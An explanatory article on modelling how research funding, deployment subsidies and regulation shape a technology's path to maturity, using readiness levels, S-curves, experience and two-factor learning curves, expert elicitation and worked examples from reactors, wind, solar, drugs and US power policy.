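# Scenario and sensitivity analysis of how investment and regulation affect a technology's path to maturity

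## What a technology's path to maturity is, and why analysts vary their assumptions

Scenario analysis and sensitivity analysis use a model to study how a technology's future depends on investment, regulation and factors that nobody controls. Suppose a government wants a new reactor design in service sooner, and wants to know whether doubling the budget would help more than cutting two years from the licensing process. Nobody can try both on the same reactor and compare, so analysts build a model of its development and run it once with the larger budget and once with the faster licensing. They then change the model's other assumptions to see whether the same option still gets the reactor into service sooner.

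The answer also depends on what the government means by success. A technology can be mature because it works, because it is cheap or performs well, or because many people use it, and it can meet these criteria decades apart. A technology's maturity trajectory is how its readiness, cost, performance and use change over time.

### Ready, cheap and widely used

Engineers grade a technology's readiness in technology readiness levels (TRLs). NASA introduced the scale in the 1980s with seven levels, and a white paper extended it to nine in 1995, according to the National Academies Press's *NASA Technology Readiness Levels*. NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)* gives each level an exit criterion, the evidence that developers must produce before they move up.

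| TRL | What the developers have done |
|---|---|
| 1 | Observed and reported the basic principles |
| 2 | Formulated a concept or an application |
| 3 | Shown by analysis and experiment that the critical function works |
| 4 | Tested a rough version in a laboratory |
| 5 | Tested a better version in a "relevant" environment, one that simulates the conditions of use |
| 6 | Demonstrated a high-fidelity prototype in a relevant environment |
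| 7 | Demonstrated a prototype in the actual operating environment |
| 8 | Completed the final system and qualified it by testing |
| 9 | Operated the system successfully in a real mission |

(NASA's heading for level 6 has "operational" where its description of the hardware has "relevant". The table follows the description.)

A TRL does not indicate a technology's price. According to the 2020 *TRA Guide* from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, a readiness assessment does not cover whether a system can meet its goals for cost, schedule or performance. Solar power was technically mature long before it was affordable. A solar cell supplied electricity to the satellite Vanguard 1 in 1958, at an enormous price, according to en:former's *Why electricity from wind and solar is becoming ever cheaper*. That flight met the requirement for level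 9, but in 1976 a watt of solar panel still cost $106, according to Our World in Data's *Learning curves*, and hardly anyone on the ground used solar panels.

Many technologies are now in that position. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, tracks 640 energy technologies. Its *Energy innovation has a commercialisation problem* (2026) counts about 115 that are commercially available but still undeployed, almost 80 of which reached level 9 more than five years ago. Around 40% of the pre-commercial designs on the list have advanced at least one level since 2020, compared with only 20% of the technologies already on sale that year. Some technologies should stall, because a better product beat them or the problem they solved went away, so the 115 are not all policy failures. But because so many stall at level 9, the IEA extends the scale to eleven levels,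 adding integration at scale and then predictable growth above commercial operation.

### How use grows

Use tends to follow an S-curve: growth is exponential at first, then roughly linear, then levels off at a ceiling. The usual formula is the logistic function, which *Modeling Technological Deployment and Renewal* (2025) gives in this form:

N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−(t − t₀)/τ))

N is the amount in use at time t, K is the ceiling, t₀ is the midpoint (when growth is fastest), and τ is a time constant (a smaller τ means faster spread). The formula comes from population biology. As *Electricity in international comparison* (2025) explains, a technology far below its ceiling grows exponentially, because its growth is proportional to the amount already in use, and growth slows as the technology nears the ceiling.

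For a technology with a ceiling of 100 gigawatts, a midpoint in 2040 and a time constant of five years, the formula gives 1.8 gigawatts in 2020, 11.9 in 2030, 50 in 2040 and 88 in 2050. A second technology with the same time constant, twice the ceiling and a midpoint three and a half years later has 1.8 gigawatts in 2020 and 12.6 in 2030, so the two are nearly indistinguishable during that decade. By 2060, the first has 98 gigawatts and the second has 193.

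The same problem arises with real technologies. In *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth*, Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues found that the ceiling of a fitted curve often shifts substantially as new data are added, and concluded that early data cannot determine it reliably. They also found that in many countries wind and solar growth slows and then picks up again, in pulses that policy changes often trigger. A fitted curve can therefore be too low if the data end after the first slowdown, or too high if they end during the early boom.

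### How cost falls

The matching rule for cost is the experience curve, also known as Wright's law after the aerospace engineer Theodore Wright, who described it in 1936. Unit cost falls by a fixed share each time cumulative production doubles. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) has the standard equations:

Y = aX^b and learning rate = 1 − 2^b

In the equation Y = aX^b, Y is the unit cost, X is the number of units ever made, a is the cost of the first unit and b is a negative exponent. The learning rate is the percentage fall in unit cost each time X doubles. At a learning rate of 20%, b is about −0.32, and three doublings reduce a cost of 100 to 80, then 64, then 51.2. Each doubling requires making as many units as have ever been made before, so a technology that has barely started can double its total several times in a few years, while an old one takes decades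 to double once.

Small differences in the assumed learning rate compound into large differences in price. Our World in Data puts solar's learning rate at 20%, an average over published studies. But its own figures imply a rate of roughly 24% per doubling of installed capacity, since the price of a watt fell from $106 in 1976 to $0.38 in 2019, over about 21 doublings. (A footnote on the page derives 19.3% from the same figures because of an arithmetic error.) At exactly 20%, the 2019 price would have been about a dollar, more than twice the actual price.

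The curve also does not apply to every technology; bicycles and coal plants, for example, do not get steadily cheaper. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, found that cost trends differ even within a wind farm. Turbines have become about 4% cheaper a year since 1980, while the rest of the investment, which includes installation and permits, has not become cheaper.

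### The budget or the licence

These two curves give a rough answer to the opening question. Suppose a technology is still in its exponential phase, its learning rate is 20%, and doubling the budget doubles the number of units built by any given date. That extra doubling makes the cost at that date 20% lower.

Cutting two years from licensing moves the whole growth curve two years earlier. If production doubles every two years, this adds one doubling, the same as the budget, so the two policies reduce cost equally. If production doubles every year, faster licensing adds two doublings and reduces cost by 36%, more than the budget does. If production doubles only every four years, faster licensing reduces cost by about 11%, less than the budget does.

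The learning rate changes the size of both effects but never which one is larger. That depends on the speed of growth, so a ministry making this choice would do better to debate growth than the learning rate. The example omits, among other things, that research money can lower cost without any production and that a head start is worth less near the ceiling. A realistic model has dozens of inputs, and few people could identify the decisive one from the equations, so analysts vary the inputs systematically.

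### Forecasts, scenarios and sensitivity analyses

A forecast is a claim about what will happen. For example, Baumgärtner and Farmer's median forecast is that solar electricity will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050. They extrapolated the decline in cost over time, a method known as Moore's law, which requires no assumption about how much solar anyone builds.

A scenario is a consistent set of assumptions about the future and their consequences, and it need not have a probability attached. For its 2025 *World Energy Outlook*, the IEA planned two exploratory scenarios, one based on current policies and one on stated policies, neither of which aims at a particular outcome. Beer (2026), in *IEA Sees Permanent Change in Energy Use, Mixed Prospects for Fossil Fuels*, reports that the next edition sets out five possible futures, four of which show only incremental reductions in fossil fuel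 demand. These five are not forecasts, so asking which one is right misreads them.

Forecasts and scenarios are less distinct than their definitions suggest, because any forecast from an experience curve depends on an assumed path for production, which is itself a scenario. Baumgärtner and Farmer would have had to choose such a path if they had used the experience curve. Today's growth cannot simply continue, since at current rates solar and wind would supply all useful energy by around 2036. With slower growth, taken from published decarbonisation scenarios, the experience curve gives $12 to $15 in 2050.

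A sensitivity analysis measures which assumptions affect the result most. Burton, Nijsse and Salter (2025), in *Policy Robustness & Uncertainty in Model-based Decision Support for the Energy Transition*, varied 30 assumptions in a model of the world's power sector. Lead times, the time it takes to build a plant and connect it to the grid, affected the global results more than any single region's price policies did.

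Their model measures time from the start of construction, so it leaves out licensing, and the result is not evidence for the quicker licence. Their ranking also comes from a one-at-a-time analysis, which changes a single input while holding the others at base values. Such a ranking can miss an interaction, where the effect of one input depends on the value of another. Global sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs together and attributes the spread of the results to them.

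### What goes into a model, and what can be wrong with it

An input is an assumption fed to a model, and an output is a result the model produces. A lever is an input that a decision maker controls. Burton and colleagues varied 30 inputs. Half were levers, such as carbon prices, subsidies and limits on new fossil fuel plants. The other half described conditions those policies would face, such as fuel prices and electricity demand.

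The success threshold is the value an output must reach to count as success. In an analysis of India, it was 393 gigawatts of solar and onshore wind by 2030, which the country's electricity authority projects. Half of the model's predictions met the threshold under current policy, and just under 95% met it under a full halt to new fossil fuel plants. The median prediction under current policy was about 390 gigawatts, so close to the threshold that a more ambitious target would have made the same policy look likely to fail.

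Parametric uncertainty is doubt about the numbers in a model. For example, the range that Burton and colleagues allowed for solar's experience curve corresponds to learning rates from about 11% to 28%. After three doublings, a cost of 100 would fall to 71 at the lowest rate and 37 at the highest. More data can narrow such a range.

Structural uncertainty is doubt about the form of the model, so changing the model's numbers does not address it. If cost falls with time rather than with production, a subsidy that doubles production does not reduce cost, whatever learning rate the model assumes. The shape of the growth curve is also uncertain. *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (Langrené, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents several S-shaped formulas alongside the logistic one. Growth peaks earlier in one of these, the Gompertz curve, so an analyst who chose it would expect the slowdown sooner.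 Analysts can check how much the model's form matters by using several models to answer the same question, which Burton and colleagues describe as still relatively rare in climate policy work.

Under deep uncertainty, the parties to a decision cannot agree on the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. A treasury, a reactor company and the site's neighbours may well be in that position. Trancik, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Informed investments in clean energy technologies*, accept that sometimes nobody can reliably quantify the uncertainty, which makes a quantitative forecast impossible. In such cases, they often advise spreading the money across all the options until more is known. That is sensible, but it gives little help to a government that can afford only one reactor.

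### Where the methods came from

Scenario analysis developed at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military. In the 1950s, Herman Kahn and others there wrote out possible courses of a nuclear war, for which there was no past data to extrapolate from. The oil company Shell brought the technique into business. By the early 1970s, before the 1973 oil shock, its planners, among them Pierre Wack, had drawn up scenarios in which the price of oil rose sharply. Wack aimed more to change managers' assumptions than to predict when the rise would happen.

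In the early 1990s the Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol published a way to divide the variance of a model's output among its inputs and their combinations. Later researchers turned it into the standard tool for ranking assumptions in sensitivity analysis.

An argument at RAND helped bring the two traditions together. When Argentina occupied the Falkland Islands in April 1982, a British task force needed weeks to get there, and everybody knew which forces were involved. Sceptics of RAND's combat simulations challenged the modellers to predict the war before it began. The modellers declined because they said their models were for insight, not prediction. The sceptics questioned the value of insight from models whose predictions could not be trusted.

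Steven Bankes of RAND argued in 1993 that analysts can learn from a model they cannot validate by running it under many different assumptions and seeing which conclusions hold. He distinguished such exploratory models from those that combine the known facts into a validated substitute for the real system. Robust decision making, a method for choosing policies under deep uncertainty, builds on this exploratory approach.

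### The steps of an analysis

Trancik and colleagues divide the work into forecasting how a technology responds to money and policy, relating that response to wider outcomes, and bringing the results to the people who decide. In practice these break down into smaller steps. For the reactor they might run like this:

1. Choose an output and a success threshold, say electricity below a certain price by 2045.
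2. Build or borrow a model in which the levers, here the budget and the licensing time, affect that output.
3. Write the scenarios, and give each uncertain input a range.
4. Run the model many times across those ranges.
5. Rank the inputs by how much of the spread in the output they account for.
6. Search the runs for the conditions under which the reactor misses the threshold.
7. Test the model on the past by hindcasting, which means fitting it to early data and checking it against later data.
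8. Compare the larger budget with the quicker licence over the whole set of futures.

Analysts seldom work straight through the steps. They return to the second step if a hindcast fails, and to the third if the top-ranked input was carelessly guessed.

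## How funding enters the model

The earlier comparison of a larger budget with a quicker licence assumed that doubling the budget doubles the number of units built. This is true only of money spent on building units. Much of the budget for a new reactor would go to laboratories, test rigs and a single demonstration plant, which add almost nothing to cumulative production. An analyst therefore has to specify what the money pays for and which model inputs it changes.

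### What money does at each stage

| Stage | What the money buys | Inputs that change |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Laboratory work on principles and materials | The chance that the concept works, and the lowest cost it could reach |
| Development | Engineering, prototypes and tests | The chance of getting a working prototype, the time it takes, and the cost of the first unit |
| Demonstration | A first full-size plant | The chance that it works in service, the date of the first sale, and the interest rate lenders charge |
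| Deployment | Subsidies and public purchases | The growth of capacity and, through it, cost |

The chances of success at each early stage are multiplied together. Suppose a reactor design has a 50% chance of getting through research, 60% through development and 70% through demonstration. Its chance of reaching the market is 21%. Adding ten percentage points at the research stage would raise that to about 25%, while adding ten at the demonstration stage would raise it to 24%. An extra point raises the overall chance most at the stage with the lowest chance of success, though it may also cost the most there.

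The durations of the stages add up, so saving a year at any stage brings the first sale a year closer. An analyst can simulate the whole path thousands of times, each time drawing at random whether the design passes each stage and how long that stage takes. In the runs where the design passes every stage, the date of the first sale sets the start of its S-curve.

The experience curve should not start much earlier than that. Ouassou, Straus and colleagues (2021), in *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization*, note that costs before commercialisation do not generally follow the curve and may even rise. Some modellers therefore hold cost constant until production passes a threshold. Without a threshold, a company that has built one prototype reactor needs only seven more for three doublings, which at a learning rate of 20% would nearly halve the modelled cost of a reactor.

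In many energy models, the modeller sets a technology's cost for each future year, regardless of how much anyone invests in it. The best plan in such a model can be to wait ten years for the technology to get cheaper, even if nobody builds any in the meantime. The alternative is endogenous learning, in which costs depend on the investments made inside the model, but this makes the model much harder to solve.

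Turton (2005), in *Measuring the Impact of Energy Technology Investment on Long-term Sustainability*, avoided the difficulty by alternating between two calculations until the costs stopped changing. The first found the cheapest mix of technologies at given costs, and the second updated the costs to reflect what was built. To measure the effect of funding, he added one-off sums either to research or to demonstration and deployment, and calculated the change per euro in outcomes such as atmospheric carbon dioxide in 2100.

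### The two-factor learning curve

Turton's model used a two-factor learning curve, in which cost depends on cumulative production and on a stock of knowledge. Research spending builds the stock and time erodes it. Klaassen, Miketa and colleagues (2003), in *Public R&D and Innovation*, give these equations (with the symbols changed here to match the experience curve):

S(t) = (1 − δ) × S(t − 1) + R(t − x)

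Y = a × X^(−α) × S^(−β)

S is the knowledge stock, measured in money. R is a year's research spending, x is the delay before that spending yields anything, and δ is the share of knowledge that goes out of date each year. Y is unit cost and X is cumulative production or capacity, as before. Doubling X while S stays the same reduces unit cost by 1 − 2^(−α), the rate of learning by doing, and doubling S while X stays the same reduces it by 1 − 2^(−β), the rate of learning by searching.

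Klaassen and colleagues fitted the curve to the cost of wind farms in Denmark, Germany and the United Kingdom, mostly in the 1990s. They found that each doubling of capacity reduced cost by 5.4%, and each doubling of the knowledge stock by 12.6%. They assumed a two-year delay and 3% depreciation rather than estimating them. The depreciation rates they cite from other work range from 1% to more than 10%.

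The following example applies those rates to a turbine that, with no new policy, will cost $1,000 per kilowatt in ten years, when cumulative capacity will be 2,000 megawatts. The knowledge stock is $200 million, and the research budget of $6 million a year exactly replaces the 3% that goes out of date.

Doubling the research budget costs the government an extra $60 million. Because of the delay, only eight years of the extra money reach the stock within the decade, and some of the knowledge it produces is obsolete by the end. The stock is then $243 million, or 1.216 times what it would have been. The exponent β is 0.194, so cost falls to 1.216^(−0.194) = 0.963 of its former value, or $963 per kilowatt.

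Suppose it subsidises another 2,000 megawatts instead, at $100 per kilowatt. Cumulative capacity doubles and the cost falls to $946, but the bill is $200 million. Per dollar, research reduces the cost more than twice as much. If the turbine were rarer, with only 200 megawatts installed by then, the same doubling would cost $20 million and the subsidy would win easily. The better use of the money thus depends on how much capacity and knowledge already exist, as well as on the two learning rates. (The subsidised turbines also generate electricity, which the research does not.)

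A higher depreciation rate makes cost respond faster to budget changes. At 10% a year, a budget of $6 million sustains a stock of only $60 million. Doubling that budget would reduce cost by 8.4% in ten years, against 3.7% in the original example, because the same added spending enlarges a smaller stock proportionally more. A budget cut would also do harm sooner. An analyst who changes the depreciation rate would also need to refit the learning rates, since the 12.6% rate assumes 3% depreciation.

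The model adds every research dollar to the knowledge stock at full value, but the history of wind power gives reason to doubt that all research spending is equally useful. Germany's 1970s programme tried to build very large turbines with knowledge from aerospace, and failed. Small German turbines, which drew on general engineering and shipbuilding, did better. Britain spent its research money mainly on turbines above 3 megawatts, while its subsidies supported turbines of 0.3 to 0.75 megawatts.

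### Separating research from experience

Most published learning rates come from one-factor curves, which have no research term. If the true rates are 5.4% for learning by doing and 12.6% for learning by searching, and capacity and the knowledge stock double together, cost falls by 17.3% with each doubling. Fitting a one-factor curve to those data would give a learning rate of 17.3%, all of it attributed to deployment.

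The error doesn't affect the forecast as long as research and deployment keep growing in step, and Ouassou and colleagues call it "mainly a philosophical issue" in that case. It matters to a government that wants to fund one without the other. If the knowledge stock stopped growing and capacity doubled three more times, the one-factor curve would predict that a cost of 100 falls to 57, when the true figure is 85.

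Jamasb (2007), in *Technical Change Theory and Learning Curves*, measured how large the difference can be, using worldwide data on electricity technologies.

| Technology | Learning by doing, one-factor curve | Learning by doing, two-factor curve | Learning by research, two-factor curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar thermal power | 22.5% | 2.2% | 5.3% |
| Offshore wind | 8.3% | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| Onshore wind | 15.7% | 13.1% | 26.8% |
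| Small hydropower | 2.8% | 0.5% | 20.6% |
| Nuclear (light water) | 53.2% | 37.6% | 23.8% |

Jamasb concludes that policies based on the one-factor rates can shift money from research to costlier and less productive deployment. The direction of the bias is more credible than the individual figures. The offshore wind estimates cover eight years, and the 1.0% is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The nuclear estimates cover 1989 to 2001, when capacity did not come close to doubling, so a rate per doubling is a long extrapolation from a small change. The nuclear estimates are also hard to reconcile with the historical record, since reactors have at times become more expensive with experience (Atouife and Jenkins, 2026, *The structure of technological learning*).

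Short data series make it hard to separate the effects of capacity and cumulative research, because both tend to rise every year. If they always double together, the data show only a combined 17.3% fall in cost. Attributing the whole fall to learning by doing fits the data perfectly, and so does attributing it all to learning by searching. Only years in which capacity and research diverge help separate the effects, and a new technology may have had few such years. Estimates from a single country often have the wrong sign, as if research made turbines more expensive.

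Klaassen and colleagues pooled data from Denmark, Germany and Britain, which gave them 34 observations instead of the 10 or 14 for a single country. The difference in policies also helped, as Germany and Britain cut wind research spending sharply from the mid-1990s while Denmark's held roughly steady. A statistical test did not reject the assumption that all three countries have the same learning rates, though with so few observations it could easily have missed a real difference.

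Causation also runs from price to adoption, because people buy more of a technology when it gets cheaper. Jamasb estimated a second equation for this effect alongside the learning curve. Where the two equations gave implausible or insignificant results, he used a simpler model, so the method varies by technology. Adding more factors does not solve the problem. Trancik and colleagues warn that curves with several factors are prone to overfitting on the data now available.

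### Mechanistic models

Mechanistic models offer another way to estimate the effect of research spending. They express a product's cost in terms of engineering quantities, such as the efficiency of a solar cell, and the analyst then identifies what changed each quantity. Spending affects cost through its effect on these quantities.

A much simplified version for a solar module is:

cost per watt = cost per square metre ÷ watts per square metre

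In bright sunshine, a square metre of panel receives about 1,000 watts. A module with an efficiency of 15% produces 150 watts per square metre, so if it costs $150 per square metre, it costs $1.00 per watt. Raising the efficiency to 20% would reduce that to $0.75. Cutting the cost of a square metre to $100 instead would reduce it to $0.67, and doing both would reduce it to $0.50.

On its own, higher efficiency would save 25 cents and the cheaper square metre 33 cents. These add up to more than the 50 cents actually saved, because each improvement is worth less once the other has happened. The modeller therefore needs a rule for dividing the 50 cents between them. Taking logarithms turns the multiplied effects into a sum, and this assigns about 21 cents to efficiency and 29 cents to the cheaper square metre.

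Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik did this in far more detail in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaics modules* (2018). Their cost equation includes the amount and price of silicon, the share of cells that pass inspection, and the size of the factory. They calculated how much each variable contributed to the fall in cost between 1980 and 2012. Higher efficiency contributed the most, almost a quarter. They then attributed the changes to research, learning by doing or economies of scale. Public and private research together contributed the most over the whole period, but after 2001, when factories grew, economies of scale contributed almost as much.

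They also found that policies to expand the market mattered a great deal, largely because a growing market led companies to pay for research and bigger factories. This makes it harder to separate research money from deployment money. A subsidy for solar panels partly funds research if the manufacturers spend their revenue on laboratories. Atouife and Jenkins apply the same reasoning to electrolysers, machines that split water to make hydrogen. One type needs scarce platinum and iridium, and they doubt that companies would work to use less of those metals without steady sales of that type.

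Researchers can test a mechanistic model by adding up its predicted effects and comparing the sum with the observed change in cost. The model also lets specialists answer questions within their expertise. In an example from Trancik and colleagues, scientists who study adsorption can estimate how much energy a carbon capture system will need but not what the plant will cost, and the model converts the energy estimate into a cost. The model's weak point is that assigning engineering changes to causes takes judgement. A thinner silicon wafer, for example, might result partly from work at a government laboratory and partly from ten years of practice on the factory floor.

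### Asking experts what a budget would buy

A technology that has never been sold may have no cost data to fit and no settled design to break into components. Analysts then use expert elicitation, asking specialists how its cost would respond to different budgets.

A typical interview begins with background material on the technology and a warning about overconfidence, since people tend to give ranges that are too narrow. The interviewer states a low budget and a year, then usually asks for a cost that has only a 10% chance of being too high, one that has only a 10% chance of being too low, and one that is equally likely to be either. The middle cost comes last so that the expert does not start from a best guess and stay close to it. The interviewer then repeats the questions for a medium and a high budget and asks for reasons. An expert might put the middle cost of a reactor at $6,000 per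 kilowatt on the low budget, $5,500 on the medium and $5,300 on the high. The answers go into the model as three probability distributions, one per budget.

Three groups ran the best-known surveys, at the University of Massachusetts Amherst (UMass), at Harvard, and at FEEM, an Italian research institute. They asked different things:

- The UMass group defined success in technical terms, such as a solar cell with a given efficiency, lifetime and cost, and asked for the probability of reaching it at a stated level of funding.
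- The Harvard group asked experts to recommend a public budget, then to estimate costs under current spending, the recommended budget, half of it and ten times it.
- The FEEM group asked for costs if European public research spending stayed the same, rose by half or doubled.

Baker, Bosetti and colleagues (2015), in *Future costs of key low-carbon energy technologies*, made the results of thirteen such surveys comparable. The surveys covered solar power, nuclear power, biofuels, electricity from biomass, and carbon capture. The team converted the answers to 2030 costs in the same currency, sorted the budgets into low, medium and high, and combined the experts' answers within each survey and then across surveys. The sorting is the roughest step, since "high" could mean double the current budget in one survey and many times that in another. A later comparison of energy models, with 740 runs,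 used the harmonised costs.

The experts expected more research money to lower costs, but they disagreed about which technologies would gain the most, which is the question that matters most to a government dividing a budget.

*Expert Judgments about RD&D and the Future of Nuclear Energy* (Anadón, Bosetti et al., 2012) surveyed 30 American and 30 European specialists. At current funding, they expected on average that existing designs would cost somewhat more in 2030 than in 2010, and that the next generation would cost more still. Nearly all recommended large increases in public funding, generally to two or three times the current level. Yet most thought the money would have only a modest effect on cost and would do more for safety, waste and the use of uranium. If they were right, the larger budget would do little for a government that judges the reactor decision by a price threshold, but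 it might do a good deal for one concerned with waste.

Expert elicitation can be biased in either direction. Specialists may promote their own field, especially if their answers could influence its funding. Trancik and colleagues describe a suspected pessimistic bias, in which experts dwell on the barriers they know and overlook possible improvements. People may also be bad at imagining cumulative change, and so underestimate how much experience will build up. The optimistic and pessimistic biases would partly cancel out, but nobody knows by how much. Early comparisons with observed costs favoured models fitted to data over expert judgement. One proposed remedy is to show experts how cost has responded to time and experience before asking for their estimates.

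### Diminishing returns and private money

The two-factor curve has diminishing returns. In the turbine example, each doubling of the knowledge stock cuts cost by the same percentage, but the first doubling takes an extra $200 million of usable knowledge and the second takes $400 million. The second cut is also smaller in dollars. Depreciation slows the fall in cost further. If the government kept the doubled budget for ever, the stock would eventually double, but it would take about 25 years to get halfway.

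Diminishing returns also appear when only some parts of a product improve. Ouassou and colleagues describe an analysis of electrolysers in which the bipolar plates initially made up 51% of the cost of a cell. After a thousandfold increase in production, their share fell to 24% because they had become cheaper faster than the rest of the cell. Further spending on better plates could then reduce the cell's cost by much less.

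Neither calculation measures how fast returns diminish in practice, and the evidence on past returns does not settle the question. The IEA's *The State of Energy Innovation 2026* reports that several long-running American research programmes produced benefits worth at least three times their cost, and that some work on geothermal energy, wind and efficient buildings returned several hundred dollars per dollar spent. These figures are averages over whole programmes, but a ministry considering an increase needs to know the return on the next dollar. That return is probably lower, because a sensible agency funds its best proposals first.

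Public money may also change how much companies spend on research. It can displace private research if a company lets the state pay for work it would have done anyway, or if public and private projects compete for the same few engineers. It can attract private research if a public programme makes a field look less risky. In the turbine example, if the stock includes private research and each public dollar displaces 50 cents of company money, doubling the public budget reduces cost by 2.0% instead of 3.7%. If each public dollar attracts 50 cents of company money, the reduction is 5.3%. An analyst who does not know which is true should vary this input widely. *Strategic investment decisions in the energy supply and demand sectors* (Marangoni, 2017) does this in its search for the best research portfolio.

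A published learning rate may already include the effect of private money attracted by public funding. Klaassen and colleagues counted only public research and acknowledge that they may have overestimated its effect. They cite an estimate that private spending on wind research worldwide was about 75% higher than public spending between 1974 and 1999. Their 12.6% learning rate may include some of what private money achieved, so an analyst who added a bonus for attracted private money could count the same gains twice.

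### Between prototype and market

The most expensive step often comes after the research has succeeded, when a full-size demonstration plant has to be built. The plant costs far more than a laboratory, and it is too risky for most lenders and too slow to pay off for most venture capital investors. People in the field call this funding gap the valley of death. The IEA counts about 115 energy technologies that are on sale but not deployed, which suggests that technologies can still struggle after the first plant works.

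A model that counts announced money as spent would greatly overestimate investment in hydrogen and in large demonstration projects. Atouife and Jenkins report that companies had announced 520 gigawatts of hydrogen electrolyser projects worldwide by 2024, but had taken final investment decisions on only 20 gigawatts. The trade outlet Energy Connects reported in March 2025 that public and private funders had earmarked around $60 billion for large demonstration projects this decade, but that most of the projects had not reached a final investment decision.

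Funding for new energy technologies has become scarcer. The IEA estimates that venture investment in energy start-ups fell for a third year in 2025, to $27 billion, partly because AI companies were competing for the same capital. Public spending on energy research fell about 2% to $55 billion. In the IEA's member countries, it is about 0.05% of GDP, half the share reached after the oil shocks of the 1970s. Several first-of-a-kind plants under construction, including some for low-emission steel and for capturing carbon dioxide from the air, needed emergency funding or cut jobs as costs rose and policy became uncertain.

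Some emerging energy technologies did advance, with 50 upgrades in readiness level in 2025, according to the same IEA report. The report also describes how, in the late 1990s, European governments helped design and test floating plants that liquefy natural gas. The European Union and the Japanese government later shared the financial risk of the first major project. Such plants provided none of the world's liquefaction capacity ten years ago, and the IEA expects them to provide more than an eighth by 2030.

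An analyst can represent the gap by lowering the chance of passing demonstration, lengthening the stage, or both. If the reactor's chance at that stage is 20% rather than 70%, its overall chance of reaching the market falls from 21% to 6%. Research funding that guaranteed success in the laboratory would raise that only to 12%. Paying for enough of the demonstration plant to restore the 70% would bring it back to 21%.

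## How regulation enters the model

Regulation affects how long each stage of a reactor's development takes, what the reactor costs, and whether anyone will pay to develop it. To include a rule in a model, the analyst has to express it as a change in one or more inputs. A single rule may change several inputs. For example, a new safety standard could delay licensing, add to the cost of each unit and exclude some designs.

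### Turning rules into inputs

| How the analyst codes the rule | Input that changes | Part of the maturity trajectory that moves |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before approval | Length of a stage | Date of the first sale, and the whole S-curve with it |
| Compliance cost | Cost of a design or of each unit | Cost and, through the price, growth in use |
| Price on a harm | Running cost of polluting competitors | Growth in use |
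| Required market share | Minimum sales by a given year | Early growth in use and, through experience, cost |
| Ban | Maximum sales, often zero | Ceiling on use, for the technology or its competitors |
| Change in expected revenue | Income that investors expect from a success | Number of projects that start each stage |
| Chance of repeal | Years in which the rule applies | Whatever the rule was moving, from the date of repeal |

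The simplest way to model a regulatory delay is to move the date of the first sale. This leaves out the cost of waiting, since the money a company has already spent earns nothing until the product sells. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the effects of proposed laws, counted both the later sales and the cost of waiting in *How Changes to Funding for the NIH...* (2025). This letter answered a question from members of Congress about what would happen if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took nine months longer to review new drug applications.

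A nine-month delay would push nine months' worth of approvals from the first year into the second. After that, the yearly number would return to normal, because each year would gain as many late approvals as it lost. Companies' costs would remain higher, however. *CBO's Model of Drug Development* (Adams 2025) gives a cost of capital of 8.6% a year, at which nine more months add about 6% to what a company has spent on trials. CBO estimated that the higher cost would prevent 3 new drugs in the first decade and 10 in each later decade, about 2% of the total.

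In the same letter, CBO estimates that a permanent 10% cut in National Institutes of Health funding to outside laboratories for research that precedes human trials would prevent 1 drug in the first decade, 9 in the second and 20 in the third. The slower review prevents more drugs over twenty years (13 against 10), but the budget cut prevents more over thirty (30 against 23), so which one appears more harmful depends on the period analyzed. CBO's model does not consider a drug's safety or value, so a review that kept a dangerous drug off the market would count only as a loss.

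Analysts often code a compliance cost as a fixed percentage of unit cost, which hides the heavier burden on companies that sell fewer units. If licensing a reactor design costs $500 million, it adds $100 per kilowatt for a company that sells five 1,000-megawatt reactors, but only $10 for one that sells fifty. A compliance cost coded as a percentage also falls as experience lowers the unit cost, while the real compliance cost may not. If permits add a constant 10 to a unit cost of 100, they make up 9% of the total at first and 16% after three doublings of cumulative production at a learning rate of 20%.

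A price on a harm, such as a carbon tax, makes a clean technology's competitors more expensive without changing the technology's own cost. At $50 per tonne of carbon dioxide, electricity from coal costs roughly $50 more per megawatt-hour and electricity from gas roughly $20 more, so the benefit to a new reactor depends on which of them it would replace. Because a reactor runs for decades, a high tax will not persuade investors to build one if they expect the next government to cut the tax. A model therefore needs to include the tax that investors expect in the future as well as today's.

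A required market share has no effect if sales would have exceeded it anyway, and it can make a subsidy redundant. *Glass Half Full* (Bermel, 2026) compares two sets of federal policies using a model of the US power sector. Offshore wind loses its tax credit in one set, but the model adds 6 gigawatts of it in both because state mandates drive the construction.

A ban enters the model as a maximum, as would a limit on the computing power that companies may use to train AI. A crude model of a ban sets new sales to zero and ignores what people do instead. In one of Bermel's scenarios, a turbine shortage works like a temporary ban. Through 2029, nobody can build gas plants that weren't already planned, so old coal plants supply the missing power.

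To model the risk of repeal, it is better to draw a separate repeal date for each run than to use the average duration of the subsidy in every run. If a ten-year subsidy faces a 10% chance of repeal before each year's payment, it pays out for 5.9 years on average and has a 35% chance of lasting all ten. Using 5.9 years in every run would leave out both the cases in which the subsidy survives and those in which it ends almost at once.

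Repeals also tend to come together, because one election can change many policies. The American tax credit for buying an electric car expired in September 2025, and the government moved to relax fuel-efficiency standards a few months later. *For the US EV Market, a More Turbulent Road Lies Ahead* (Kashin et al., 2026) reports that electric car sales fell 4% in 2025 after a record year, and that companies cancelled at least $19.9 billion of planned factories. A model that drew each repeal independently would produce too few years like 2025. Governments also amend rules without repealing them. Congress, for example, widened an exemption from drug-price negotiation for treatments of rare diseases. *Expanded price negotiation exemption for orphan drugs to cost Medicare $8.8B* (Fierce Healthcare) gives that cost as a ten-year total.

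### American power policy before and after 2025

Bermel's comparison, published at MIT in July 2026, covers a large change in policy. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 gave tax credits to clean power. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 phased out the credits for wind and solar and restricted others. The earlier scenario keeps the 2022 law and the Biden administration's pollution rules for power plants. The later scenario has the 2025 law and none of those rules. These are averages over 2025 to 2035:

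| Result | Later policies compared with earlier ones |
|---|---|
| Clean capacity added since 2021 | 74% kept |
| Clean generation added since 2021 | 71% kept |
| Emissions cuts since 2021 | 67% kept |
| Onshore wind capacity added | 47% kept |
| Large-scale solar capacity added | 80% kept |
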